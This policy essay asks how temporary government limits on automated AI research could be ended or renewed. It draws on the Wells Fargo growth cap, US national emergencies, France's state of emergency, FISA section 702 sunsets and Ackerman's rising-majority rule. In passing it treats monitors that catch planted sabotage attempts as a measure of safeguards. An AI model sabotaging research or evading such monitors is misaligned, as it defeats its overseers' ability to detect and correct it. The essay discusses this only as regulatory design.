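Capital ratios don't reveal every kind of bad management. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had enough capital, but its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission in order to meet sales targets. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the bank's parent company, barred that company from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had at the end of 2017 (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). This cap is the nearest precedent for limiting the growth of a single AI company.

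The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) listed what the bank had to do before it could grow. Within 60 days it had to submit plans for a more effective board and better risk management. Once the Fed accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have outside experts acceptable to the Fed review the results by 30 September 2018. The Fed then had to be satisfied with the review and confirm in writing that the bank had met every condition. None of these conditions set a numerical target or required a fall in complaints or violations.

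On that timetable the cap could have ended within a year, but it lasted more than seven. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, attributes much of the early delay to the bank. The Fed found the first plans, from April 2018, too incomplete to evaluate. It gave the bank 90 days to revise them, then extended the deadline twice. In March 2019 it rejected the second version, partly because of errors and "illogical timeframes". A year later the bank still had no fully acceptable plans.

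Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee disagreed with the Democrats about much else, including whether the bank was too big to manage, but their report, *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), also found that the bank's submissions to its regulators were often late or incomplete. It blamed a shortage of in-house expertise in managing risk. The Democratic report added that key leaders had concentrated on getting the cap lifted instead of fixing the weaknesses behind it. According to press reports, the Fed accepted a plan in early 2021 and the bank submitted the outside review in 2024. If so, it took about three years to agree on a plan and more than four to carry it out and check the work.

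The cap was also a weak incentive at first. Wells Fargo expected it to reduce profit by $300 million to $400 million in 2018, a year in which it earned about $22 billion. The cap was a fixed sum, so it became tighter as prices rose by about 30%. The order set no automatic penalty for a bad plan. An undercapitalized bank faces stricter treatment as soon as the regulator rejects its plan, but after two rejections Wells Fargo received only a warning that a third might lead to further action.

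The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco evaluated the outside review and did its own checks. It and the Fed's director of supervision recommended lifting the cap, and the Fed's board voted to do so on 30 May 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025). The decision became public on 3 June. Michael Barr, a board member who had led supervision until that February, said Wells Fargo had achieved "successful remediation to the required standard", according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

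In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters asked the Fed to reverse the decision. They pointed out that three other agencies had acted against the bank in the previous nine months. One found weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls, another fined it $35 million over its treatment of investment clients, and a third sued it over payment fraud but later dropped the case. Warren and Waters also complained that the Fed had justified the decision in a vague two-page order.

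The complaint about reasons is stronger. The cap's conditions covered plans, their implementation and a review, so a bank could meet them all and still break other rules. It is fair to ask whether those were the right conditions, but the time to settle that was 2018, when the Fed imposed the cap. The Fed could, however, have published much more about how it judged that the bank had met them. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the Fed decided carefully or did the bank a favour.

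The order stayed in force after the Fed lifted the cap. The bank still had to show that its improvements worked and would last, and a second outside review had to confirm this. The Fed ended the whole action on 5 March 2026, nine months after it announced the end of the cap (Federal Reserve, 2026). Separating the conditions let the bank grow once it had made the changes, while keeping it under the order until there was evidence that they would last.

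### Whether corrective action came too late

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, evaluated prompt corrective action in 2011, after the financial crisis. Every bank that failed after low capital triggered the process cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison slightly understates the system's benefit because it leaves out banks that recovered after regulators made them raise capital. Still, it suggests that much of the damage had happened before capital fell below the threshold. Capital falls only when a bank recognises its losses, and the auditors found that other signs of trouble, such as poor earnings, often appeared earlier.

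Silicon Valley Bank failed without ever reaching the trigger for corrective action. It was in the top capital category when depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. Rising interest rates had greatly reduced the value of its bonds, but most of that loss didn't count against its capital under the rules for banks of its size. Supervisors had already found many weaknesses, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

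The Fed was also slow to act on Wells Fargo. Its staff identified basic weaknesses in the bank's risk management in December 2012 and then relied on private letters for five years, according to the House Financial Services Committee report. Customers could not know about the problem, and the bank had little reason to fix it quickly.

Under the 1991 law, if a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general normally has six months to report why, including how well the regulator did its job. Anyone can request the report. An AI law could usefully require the same after a serious incident at a company if officials had recently relaxed its controls.

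### What an AI regulator could copy

Regulators could set capital thresholds because they had many bank failures to learn from. More than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2011, and the insurance fund protected depositors each time. Automated AI research has no comparable record, no agreed equivalent of the capital ratio for measuring how close a company is to losing control of its models, and no fund that could repair the worst outcome. Its regulators can't rely on past failures to correct a threshold, because the first failure might be irreversible.

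An AI exit rule would therefore probably look more like the Wells Fargo order than the capital table, and rely on plans, outside reviewers and a judgement by officials. To avoid some of that order's problems, the law could give the regulator 60 days to answer each plan, tighten the control automatically when the regulator rejects one, and require it to publish its reasons for any release. Under the invented 90-day law, for example, a company that submitted an unacceptable plan might have to wait 120 days instead of 90.

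Drafters should be careful about copying a fixed cap. Banks grow by a few per cent in most years, so a frozen bank falls behind slowly and can't expand very suddenly when the limit ends. If usable computing power doubled every year, an AI company frozen for seven years would have less than 1% of the computing power of an unrestricted rival. It might have the money to catch up quickly once the freeze ended, which would bring back the problem of overhang.

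The rule for undercapitalized banks is a better model. These banks can grow if the growth is consistent with an accepted plan and their ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough. An AI company could similarly increase its automated research only in quarters when its safeguards had measurably improved, for example when its monitors caught a larger share of planted sabotage attempts. This would give the company a reason to work on safeguards from the start, and computing power could grow gradually while the control was in place.

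The owner's guarantee could carry over too. An AI company could have to keep a large sum in escrow for four quarters after release and forfeit it if the regulator found that its safety case had been misleading. This would help most against exaggeration and carelessness, and much less against dangers the company had not noticed.

Four clean quarters would be weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Quarterly reports are best at revealing problems that build up gradually and appear in the accounts. Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy capital ratios for years before it collapsed in two days. Regulators partly address this by testing the largest banks every year against a hypothetical recession. An AI regulator could likewise require a company to pass severe tests before controls are lifted, and treat a year without problems as only a minimum requirement.

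## How declared emergencies end, and why many do not

The banking panic of 1933 was soon over, but the national emergency that Roosevelt declared in response stayed in force for more than 40 years. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying what would happen if Congress ended the emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The senators knew of no others, but they found three more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). These were Roosevelt's and two of Richard Nixon's, Little writes on the History channel's website.

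Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. Each new emergency has an expiry date, regular reviews and a fast vote on termination, which are most of the limits someone drafting an AI control might think to include. Yet the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

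### How the Act is supposed to work

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the president declares an emergency by sending Congress a proclamation, publishing it in the government's official journal and naming the laws he intends to use. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency and grants no powers itself, but a declaration makes available more than 130 provisions in other laws. Presidents have mostly used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis for most American sanctions, which lets them block dealings with foreign countries and people.

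A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. The notice need only be a few sentences long. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the oldest emergency still in force, which President Jimmy Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The reasons given are that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages are still being carried out. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported a similar renewal in September.

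Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending each emergency, under the Act. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, who had helped design the Act, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The researchers found no public record of Congress discussing termination again until 2005 or 2006, when a member of the House introduced a resolution to end an emergency. Congress now treats the review as optional, and the Act attaches no consequence to skipping it.

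The president can end an emergency at any time, and Congress can end it by resolution. After a member introduces a resolution, a committee has 15 days to report it and the full chamber has three more to vote, but nothing enforces these deadlines. Ending an emergency doesn't cancel penalties incurred while it lasted. An AI law should copy that rule, or a company could break the 90-day wait in the law's last month and avoid the fine.

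### From a simple majority to two thirds

The National Emergencies Act was meant to let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. Even with every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators would have been enough.

Congress lost a way to end emergencies because of a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had agreed to let him stay. The House of Representatives overturned their decision by its own vote, under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and giving the president the chance to veto it. The National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go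 to the president, so Congress could no longer rely on that method.

In 1985 Congress changed the law so that ending a national emergency takes a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any bill. Presidents rarely sign resolutions ending emergencies they want to keep, so ending one usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

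The emergency at the Mexican border shows how hard it can be for Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. President Trump declared it in February 2019 to pay for a border wall. Congress had repeatedly refused him the money, as Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the number required. Congress tried again that autumn and failed again. The emergency ended in January 2021 because a new president revoked it, and Trump restored it on the day he returned to office in 2025.

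In 2025 House leaders also used a procedural rule to avoid a vote on ending an emergency. Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada under an emergency over drug trafficking, and a Democrat introduced a resolution to end that emergency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, Republicans adopted a rule that barred floor debate until the Supreme Court had ruled on the tariffs. Under the rule, days did not count as days for the purposes of the Act, so the 15-day limit never ran out.

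House leaders lost a vote to keep the block in place in February 2026, and the House passed the resolution by 219 to 211. The Washington Times (2026) noted that this was far below the two-thirds needed to override a veto. With 430 members voting, the resolution fell 68 votes short of that threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted a White House adviser's assurance that the president would prevent any repeal.

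Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed the tariffs but left the emergencies behind them in place, because the Court did not decide whether an emergency existed. In March Trump renewed the emergency he had declared over the trade deficit.

Congress has succeeded in ending a declared emergency once, in 2023, when it ended the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate vote was 68 to 23. President Joe Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, and he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

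### How past emergencies ended

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations from 1979 to June 2026. Sorting them by outcome gives this result:

| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A president revoked it | 32 |
| It lapsed, or the record shows neither renewal nor revocation | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Nobody had ended it by June 2026 | 53 |

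The last figure is slightly higher than the November count of 51, partly because some entries modify older emergencies. More than half of these 53 began in 2018 or earlier. The 32 emergencies that presidents revoked lasted a median of just over four years, though four of them ended only because a new declaration on the same subject replaced them.

Automatic expiry has mattered very little. Nobody seems to have renewed or revoked the emergency over the 2009 flu pandemic, for example, so it expired. The only emergency that the list marks as expired, over Russian uranium, ended a year after a new declaration had covered the same property. In 2018 an emergency over Iran, separate from the 1979 one, technically lapsed for two months because officials were late with the renewal notice.

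The total grows because presidents have declared about two emergencies a year and fewer than one a year has ended. A reasonable defence of this record is that the policies are still current, although the word "emergency" is out of date. Most of the declarations support sanctions, which would lose their legal basis if the president let the declarations lapse. Congress mostly approves of the sanctions and does not want to vote on them every year.

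Reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress passes a law renewing them, as a July 2024 text, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024), would require. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, proposed in November with the legal scholar Joshua Braver that declarations last only 10 to 14 days without new legislation. The Brennan Center suggests 30 days. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Yearly votes on 51 emergencies would mean about one a week, so a workable version would have to exempt sanctions or group them together.

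### France, 2015 to 2017

France already had a rule like the one the reformers want. Under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency, but it ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it by statute.

President François Hollande's government declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Police could then search homes without a judge's warrant, which they did more than 4,000 times, and the interior minister could place people under house arrest. Parliament extended the emergency six times:

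| Statute | Extended to | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | The Paris attacks |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | Continuing threat |
| May 2016 | July 2016 | European football championship and Tour de France |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | Lorry attack in Nice |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | Presidential and parliamentary elections |
| July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a new anti-terrorism law |

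On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week Parliament extended the emergency. The attack happened while the emergency powers were in force, so it was at least as good an argument that they did not work as that they were still needed, but few politicians wanted to be responsible for lifting them.

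Later extensions also passed with fewer votes. The National Assembly, which has 577 members, approved the first by 551 to 6 and the third by 46 to 20. A rule requiring a larger majority for each extension would have to measure it against all members, because 46 to 20 is already 70% of the votes cast.

The emergency ended when a statute of October 2017 put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, but only with a judge's prior approval. They could confine a suspect to his town, but no longer to his house. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

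### Do powers ratchet up?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expands in a crisis and then shrinks, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have gained, laws stay in force, and the public gets used to a larger state. Roosevelt, for example, closed the banks in 1933 under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 for the First World War.

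The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the evidence for such a ratchet is weak. If people accept emergency powers because they are afraid, it isn't clear why they would keep accepting them once the fear has passed. Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, despite two world wars and the Cold War. Congress repealed the wartime Sedition Act of 1918 two years after the war. Some powers may also last because the crisis showed that they were useful, in which case their survival is not a failure.

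The spending figures are consistent with either reading. American federal spending was about 10% of the economy in 1940, above 40% in 1944 and about 11% in 1948, so nearly all of the wartime increase was reversed. Higgs could point to the remaining percentage point, but it is hard to know what spending would have been in 1948 without the war. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars.

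Posner and Vermeule's best cases are about civil liberties, where the people restricted have strong reasons to demand that the restrictions end, while Higgs's are about taxes, agencies and economic controls. An AI control is closer to Higgs's cases because it comes with a regulator and changes how companies compete, so his argument deserves more weight here than the spending figures alone would justify. This doesn't mean that every power survives. The tariff ruling this February was a clear reversal, although Michael McConnell's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, in City Journal, describes an era of executive power that has only expanded since 2001.

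Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter, because researchers seem to have studied why governments declare emergencies much more than how long emergencies last. The well-known long emergencies are extreme cases: Syria's ran from 1963 to 2011, Egypt's from 1981 to 2012, and Israel has been in one since 1948. New Zealand's national COVID-19 emergency lasted seven weeks. Under New Zealand law, a declaration runs for only seven days at a time, and the government let the last one expire on the day a new statute gave it replacement powers.

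### Who could end the 90-day law

The answer depends on which of these arrangements the drafter copies:

| Arrangement | What keeps the wait in force | What ends it | If everyone stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American emergencies | A yearly notice from the president | The president, or two thirds of both houses | It lapses within a year |
| French emergency | A new statute for each extension | A majority that declines to extend | It lapses on the set date |
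| Khanna's planned ban | Nothing further | An agency's approval, or a new law | It stays |

Copying the American arrangement would let the president alone decide whether the 90-day law continued. The president could renew it every year with a short notice or end it by sending none. Congress could then restore it only by passing a new law, with two thirds of both houses if the president vetoed it. Presidents usually renew emergencies because emergencies add to their powers. A limit on AI research mostly burdens companies, so a president under pressure from them might well let it lapse without explaining whether the danger had passed. The law could require a published finding, measured against the release threshold, for both renewal and expiry, a requirement the Iran notice would not meet.

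Requiring a statute for each extension puts legislators on record, as in France. In the United States it also gives the president a veto over every extension, so a control could end even if most of Congress wanted to keep it. *Chadha* rules out the compromise of letting Congress decide alone by simple majority. American drafters therefore have to write the exits into the original law, as dates or as conditions that an agency applies and courts can review.

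The law should also provide for the possibility that a court strikes down one of the ways to end the controls. For seven years, the 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. *Chadha* removed that power, and every emergency stayed in force. The law could have the controls expire six months after such a ruling unless Congress passes a new law.

Reviews also need consequences. The House's calendar maneuver is a reason to attach them to the control itself, because a chamber can always suspend its own deadlines. For example, the wait could fall from 90 days to 60 if the legislature had not voted by the review date, but legislators who wanted a shorter wait could then get it by blocking the vote. If a missed vote prolonged the wait instead, they would gain nothing by blocking it, but the wait might last as long as some of the sanctions have.

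France's experience also suggests that the 90-day law might be replaced by a permanent system, such as licensing with a 14-day wait. That could be good if the temporary law had taught officials which parts were worth keeping. But legislators should be able to vote on the replacement separately from ending the emergency. In 2017, French deputies who disliked the new police powers knew that if they rejected them, the government could ask for a seventh extension of the state of emergency.

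## Time limits and renewal votes that need rising majorities

The simplest way to make the 90-day law temporary is to give it an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that a sunset clause reverses the burden of proof, because people who want to keep a rule have to justify renewing it. Dickinson and Frazier think legislators usually regulate AI too early, so they want an expiry date on any AI law that passes. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes many state AI laws for having no expiry date and collecting too little data to show whether they work.

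The yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act show that an expiry date alone achieves little. The drafter also has to decide how long each term lasts, what ends on the expiry date, what legislators must know before they vote, and whether they can renew the law as part of another bill.

### A surveillance power that expired and kept running

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let American intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' calls and emails from American companies without a court order for each person. Congress never made the power permanent, but renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time until 20 April 2026.

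The main dispute is about the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, which end up in the same databases and which the FBI can search without a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) argues that the renewal deadlines have made Congress examine this in public. The 2024 renewal barred the FBI, with some exceptions, from searching purely for evidence of crime. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Justice Department's inspector general gave the 2024 reforms part of the credit for better compliance, although searches had begun to fall before the reforms passed.

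The same renewal also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. A leading senator promised to narrow it again, but Congress dropped the fix from that year's defence bill. People can use a renewal vote to expand a power as well as to limit it.

Congress mostly responded to the 2026 deadline by delaying. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so Congress extended the power by ten days (Michigan Public, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). On 29 April the House approved three more years by 235 to 191 (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), but the next day Congress extended it by only six weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On 5 June another extension failed in the Senate when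 seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the power lapsed the next day.

A three-year deal had seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Democrats who normally supported the programme objected to Pulte holding its powers and refused to renew it while he was in line for the job. Trump's own condition was unrelated to surveillance. He said he would oppose any extension that did not come with an election bill, as *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash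 Over Extension* (2026) reported.

The lapse changed little because, under the statute, orders and directives already in force continue until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that no court had tested this arrangement. That is true of Section 702, but in 2008 the surveillance court upheld directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had similar wording and had already expired.

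The 90-day law needs a clause of the same kind, so that waits already under way continue after it expires. Companies' newest models would then enter research one after another over three months, which would make the increase in research speed less sudden. The clause should also define when training ends, because a company could otherwise declare a model finished the day after the law expired and avoid the wait.

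Ninety days is about the right length for such a tail. Section 702 allows nine months, which has let Congress tolerate the lapse, and by early December it had still not renewed the power.

### Renewal inside another bill

Supporters of section 702 now hope to attach its renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they want to renew it before the new Congress sits, because its Democratic majority would probably reform the law. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations objected in a November letter (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, Demand Progress, 2026). They want an open debate and a warrant requirement.

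Bundling can therefore end a control that might have survived a separate vote, or save one that might have failed. An AI law could require a separate vote on a bill that only renews the control. A later Congress could override that requirement, but procedural rules can make that harder. The Senate, for example, has a rule against putting unrelated provisions in certain budget bills, and waiving it takes 60 votes. No rule can stop a legislator from voting against renewal because of an unrelated grievance, as the argument over Pulte shows.

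### New York's housing emergency

New York City's rent controls depend on a declared housing emergency. State law allows the city to declare one only while no more than 5% of its rental homes are vacant. About every three years, the Census Bureau surveys the city's housing, and the city council then votes on whether the emergency continues. If the vacancy rate rises above 5%, the council must declare the emergency over.

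The rate has stayed below 5% in every survey since the 1960s. It reached 4.54% in 2021, during the pandemic, and fell to 1.41% in 2023. The council then renewed the controls until 1 April 2027.

Supporters can reasonably say that New York has been short of housing for all that time. Critics reply that the controls help keep the vacancy rate low. Tenants with cheap leases seldom move, and owners keep some empty apartments off the market, where they don't count as available, when the permitted rent wouldn't pay for repairs. If the critics are right, the controls make it harder for the emergency to end by its own test. A limit on AI research would distort its indicator in the opposite direction.

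The survey is worth copying because an outside body collects the figure in roughly the same way each time and legislators see it before they vote. Dickinson and Frazier recommend that a law specify in advance who reviews it, what they measure and which findings lead to changes, but they warn that a badly designed review becomes a bureaucratic show. The public could not read the court's March ruling on section 702 while Congress debated renewal, and the government still has not published it.

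New York also tried ordinary sunset dates. Until 2019 the state legislature had to renew the underlying rent laws every few years, and it sometimes missed the deadline by a few days. Landlords' allies used the 1997 deadline to win looser rules. In 2019 tenants' allies won stricter rules and abolished the sunset dates.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

All these renewals needed only a simple majority. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger majorities as emergency powers were extended. After a major terrorist attack, the government could use the powers without legislative approval for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then keep them in force for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

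Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, warned of a permanent, large-scale loss of basic rights. He expected that few democracies could keep 80% of legislators behind an emergency for long unless terrorists kept striking. He argued that the rule would also make governments use their powers more cautiously, because they would soon need their opponents' votes. It would help legislators with doubts too, since someone who had already voted twice for the emergency could oppose the third extension without looking weak on terrorism.

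Ackerman also wanted opposition members to chair the oversight committees and hold most of the seats. The committees would have full access to government documents and report to the legislature before each vote. For an AI control, such a committee could receive the outside evaluators' unredacted reports, which would give doubtful legislators a better source than the regulator's summary.

If Congress applied his percentages to the 90-day law and counted all members, renewal would need these votes:

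| Vote | Share needed | Senate votes needed | Senators who could end the law | House votes needed | Representatives who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First renewal | 60% | 60 | 41 | 261 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 70 | 31 | 305 | 131 |
| Third and later | 80% | 80 | 21 | 348 | 88 |

Neither party has held 261 House seats since January 1993, so the law would need support from both parties from the first renewal on. Counting only votes cast, as in France, would weaken the rule. For example, the House passed the six-week extension of section 702 by 261 votes to 111, which was exactly 60% of all members but 70% of those voting.

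The earlier votes on section 702 give a rough idea of how strict the rule is:

| Renewal | House votes in favour | Senate votes in favour | Ackerman's requirement | Result under his rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 301 | 73 | 261 and 60 | Renewed |
| 2018 | 256 | 65 | 305 and 70 | Ended |
| 2024 | 273 | 60 | 348 and 80 | Ended, had it lasted until then |

The comparison is unfair because Ackerman's terms last two months and these lasted years. Members would also have bargained differently under a stricter rule. In 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data. If renewal had needed a larger majority, supporters would probably have accepted the warrant to win more votes, and the programme might have survived in a milder form. The best argument for rising majorities is that the minority could obtain changes without ending the control.

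### South Africa's version

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution contains a milder form of the rule, which Ackerman called the first of its kind. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension requires a majority of all members, and each later one requires 60%, or 240 of the 400. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote, and courts can review the emergency, according to the text in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*.

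South Africa's rising-majority rule seems to be untested, because the country has apparently not declared a state of emergency since the constitution took effect in 1997. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government instead used a disaster law, under which a minister could extend the state of disaster a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. The disaster law probably suited an epidemic better, since it doesn't allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, but it also let the government avoid the votes. An administration that expected to lose a 60% vote on an AI control might likewise turn to other powers, such as export controls or a national emergency that the president can renew.

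The protection a 60% threshold gives also depends on how many seats the largest party holds. Ackerman noted that the African National Congress won 266 seats in 1999, enough to extend an emergency by itself. In 2024 it won 159, too few to do so.

### When the danger is growing

Rising majorities suit a danger that fades, or one that people overestimate because they are frightened. If AI systems became more capable during each term, the law would need more votes as the danger grew. Under the 80% rule, 21 senators could end the 90-day law even if the other 79 were convinced that lifting it risked a catastrophe. Those 21 could come from states with about 3% of the American population, and a company that wanted the law gone would only have to persuade them.

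Ackerman's own reasoning partly supports this objection. He thought a constitution should treat terrorism differently from threats to a state's survival. The harm he most wanted to limit was the jailing of innocent people for months, and a control that makes companies wait 90 days does nothing comparable. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction therefore can't adopt his percentages unchanged, although someone who mainly fears that regulators will entrench themselves might.

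He would also have rejected an acceleration warning as a trigger. He insisted on an actual attack, because security services always report serious threats and a government could cite secret reports whenever it wanted more power. But a warning meant to prevent the AI equivalent of an attack has to come before it. The legislature can reduce the risk of manipulation by requiring officials to publish the measurements behind the warning.

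The usual reply is that ordinary law, rather than emergency powers, should handle a lasting danger. If AI research still needs limits after two years, Congress should pass a permanent licensing system with hearings and appeals. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted all talk of leaving the ordinary constitution behind in times of peril. The reply works better for AI than for terrorism. Congress can regulate companies' research by ordinary statute, but a legislature can't simply make detention without the usual evidence permanent, because such detention conflicts with basic rights.

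That weakens the rule, however, because a percentage written into an American statute doesn't bind later Congresses. An ordinary bill needs 218 representatives, 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Supporters of a control who had 60 senators would pass a new law instead of finding 70 or 80 to renew the old one. South Africa's percentages are binding because they are in its constitution. If the president opposed the control, even the first renewal would need two thirds of both houses, more than Ackerman's 60%.

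In the United States, the steps above 60% would mostly push Congress to replace the temporary law, which is useful only if a replacement is ready. The 90-day law could require the regulator to submit a draft before the first vote that needs 60%, though the draft might be late, given the delays over gain-of-function research.

Ackerman also proposed a rule that an AI law should leave out. If an emergency lapsed because it fell short of 80%, declaring a new one would also take 80% at first, and the requirement would fall to a simple majority over six months. This stops a government from evading the rising majorities by ending an emergency and immediately declaring another. In an AI law, the rule could prevent a quick response if a new model turned out to be much more dangerous than expected. Requiring a new warning based on new evidence would be enough to prevent the evasion.

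### How long a term should be

Ackerman's two months would be too short for the 90-day law, because the first model it covered would still be waiting when the law came up for renewal. Finke's five years would be far too long, and even two years, the last full term of section 702, would be too long because models change so quickly. Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index in late October 2026 had a successor by mid-November. A law that ran for a year without review would apply to models that lawmakers had not seen when they passed it.

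Gathering evidence also takes time. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and legislators would need perhaps a month to read and debate a similar one. Six months is long enough for both, and for the two quarterly measurements that the release threshold in the earlier example requires.

Very short terms also increase the chance of an accidental lapse. If each renewal vote had a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to AI, a law with two-month terms would have about a 31% chance of getting through the 11 renewals it needs to last two years. With six-month terms it would need only three renewals, and the chance would be about 73%.

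A sensible compromise is a first term of six months, followed by one-year terms. The law would then need two renewals to last two years, with an 81% chance of getting both. Later terms can be longer because the regulator could still shorten the wait at its quarterly reviews without a vote. As in South Africa, the first renewal would need a majority of all members and later ones 60%, with no further increases. In Congress, the first renewal would also need a fast-track procedure, because 41 senators could otherwise block it by refusing to end debate.

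The House left for a recess the day before section 702 expired. An expiry date in late January or late July would avoid the August break, the September budget deadline and the weeks after an election when defeated members can still vote. In 2024 the Senate missed the midnight deadline for section 702 and approved the renewal shortly afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To prevent such a lapse, the law could allow one 30-day extension if either chamber had not voted by the expiry date. Leaders who blocked the vote would gain a month at most. If a chamber voted against renewal, the law would end on its original date.

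## Relaxing controls in stages, with probation and automatic return

Between renewal votes, the regulator could shorten the 90-day wait in stages. The law would have to specify which limit to loosen, how far to loosen it each time, how long to watch the looser rule before loosening it further (the probation period), and what would bring the old rule back. Under a snap-back clause, the old rule returns automatically, or returns unless someone acts to stop it.

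### What to loosen first

When a law sets several limits, it is better to loosen them one at a time. Becker's California bill, for instance, combines a cap on computing power with a waiting period. If officials loosened both at once and the monitors then began to miss planted sabotage, nobody could tell which change had caused the failures.

In modelling by the AI Futures Project, an age rule for research models allows faster progress while AI is fairly weak, and slower progress once it is strong, than minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety do. The group most wants to slow the later period, when haste is riskier and stronger models could make better use of the extra time. This is a reason for a regulator with both limits to loosen the computing cap first and the restriction on new models last.

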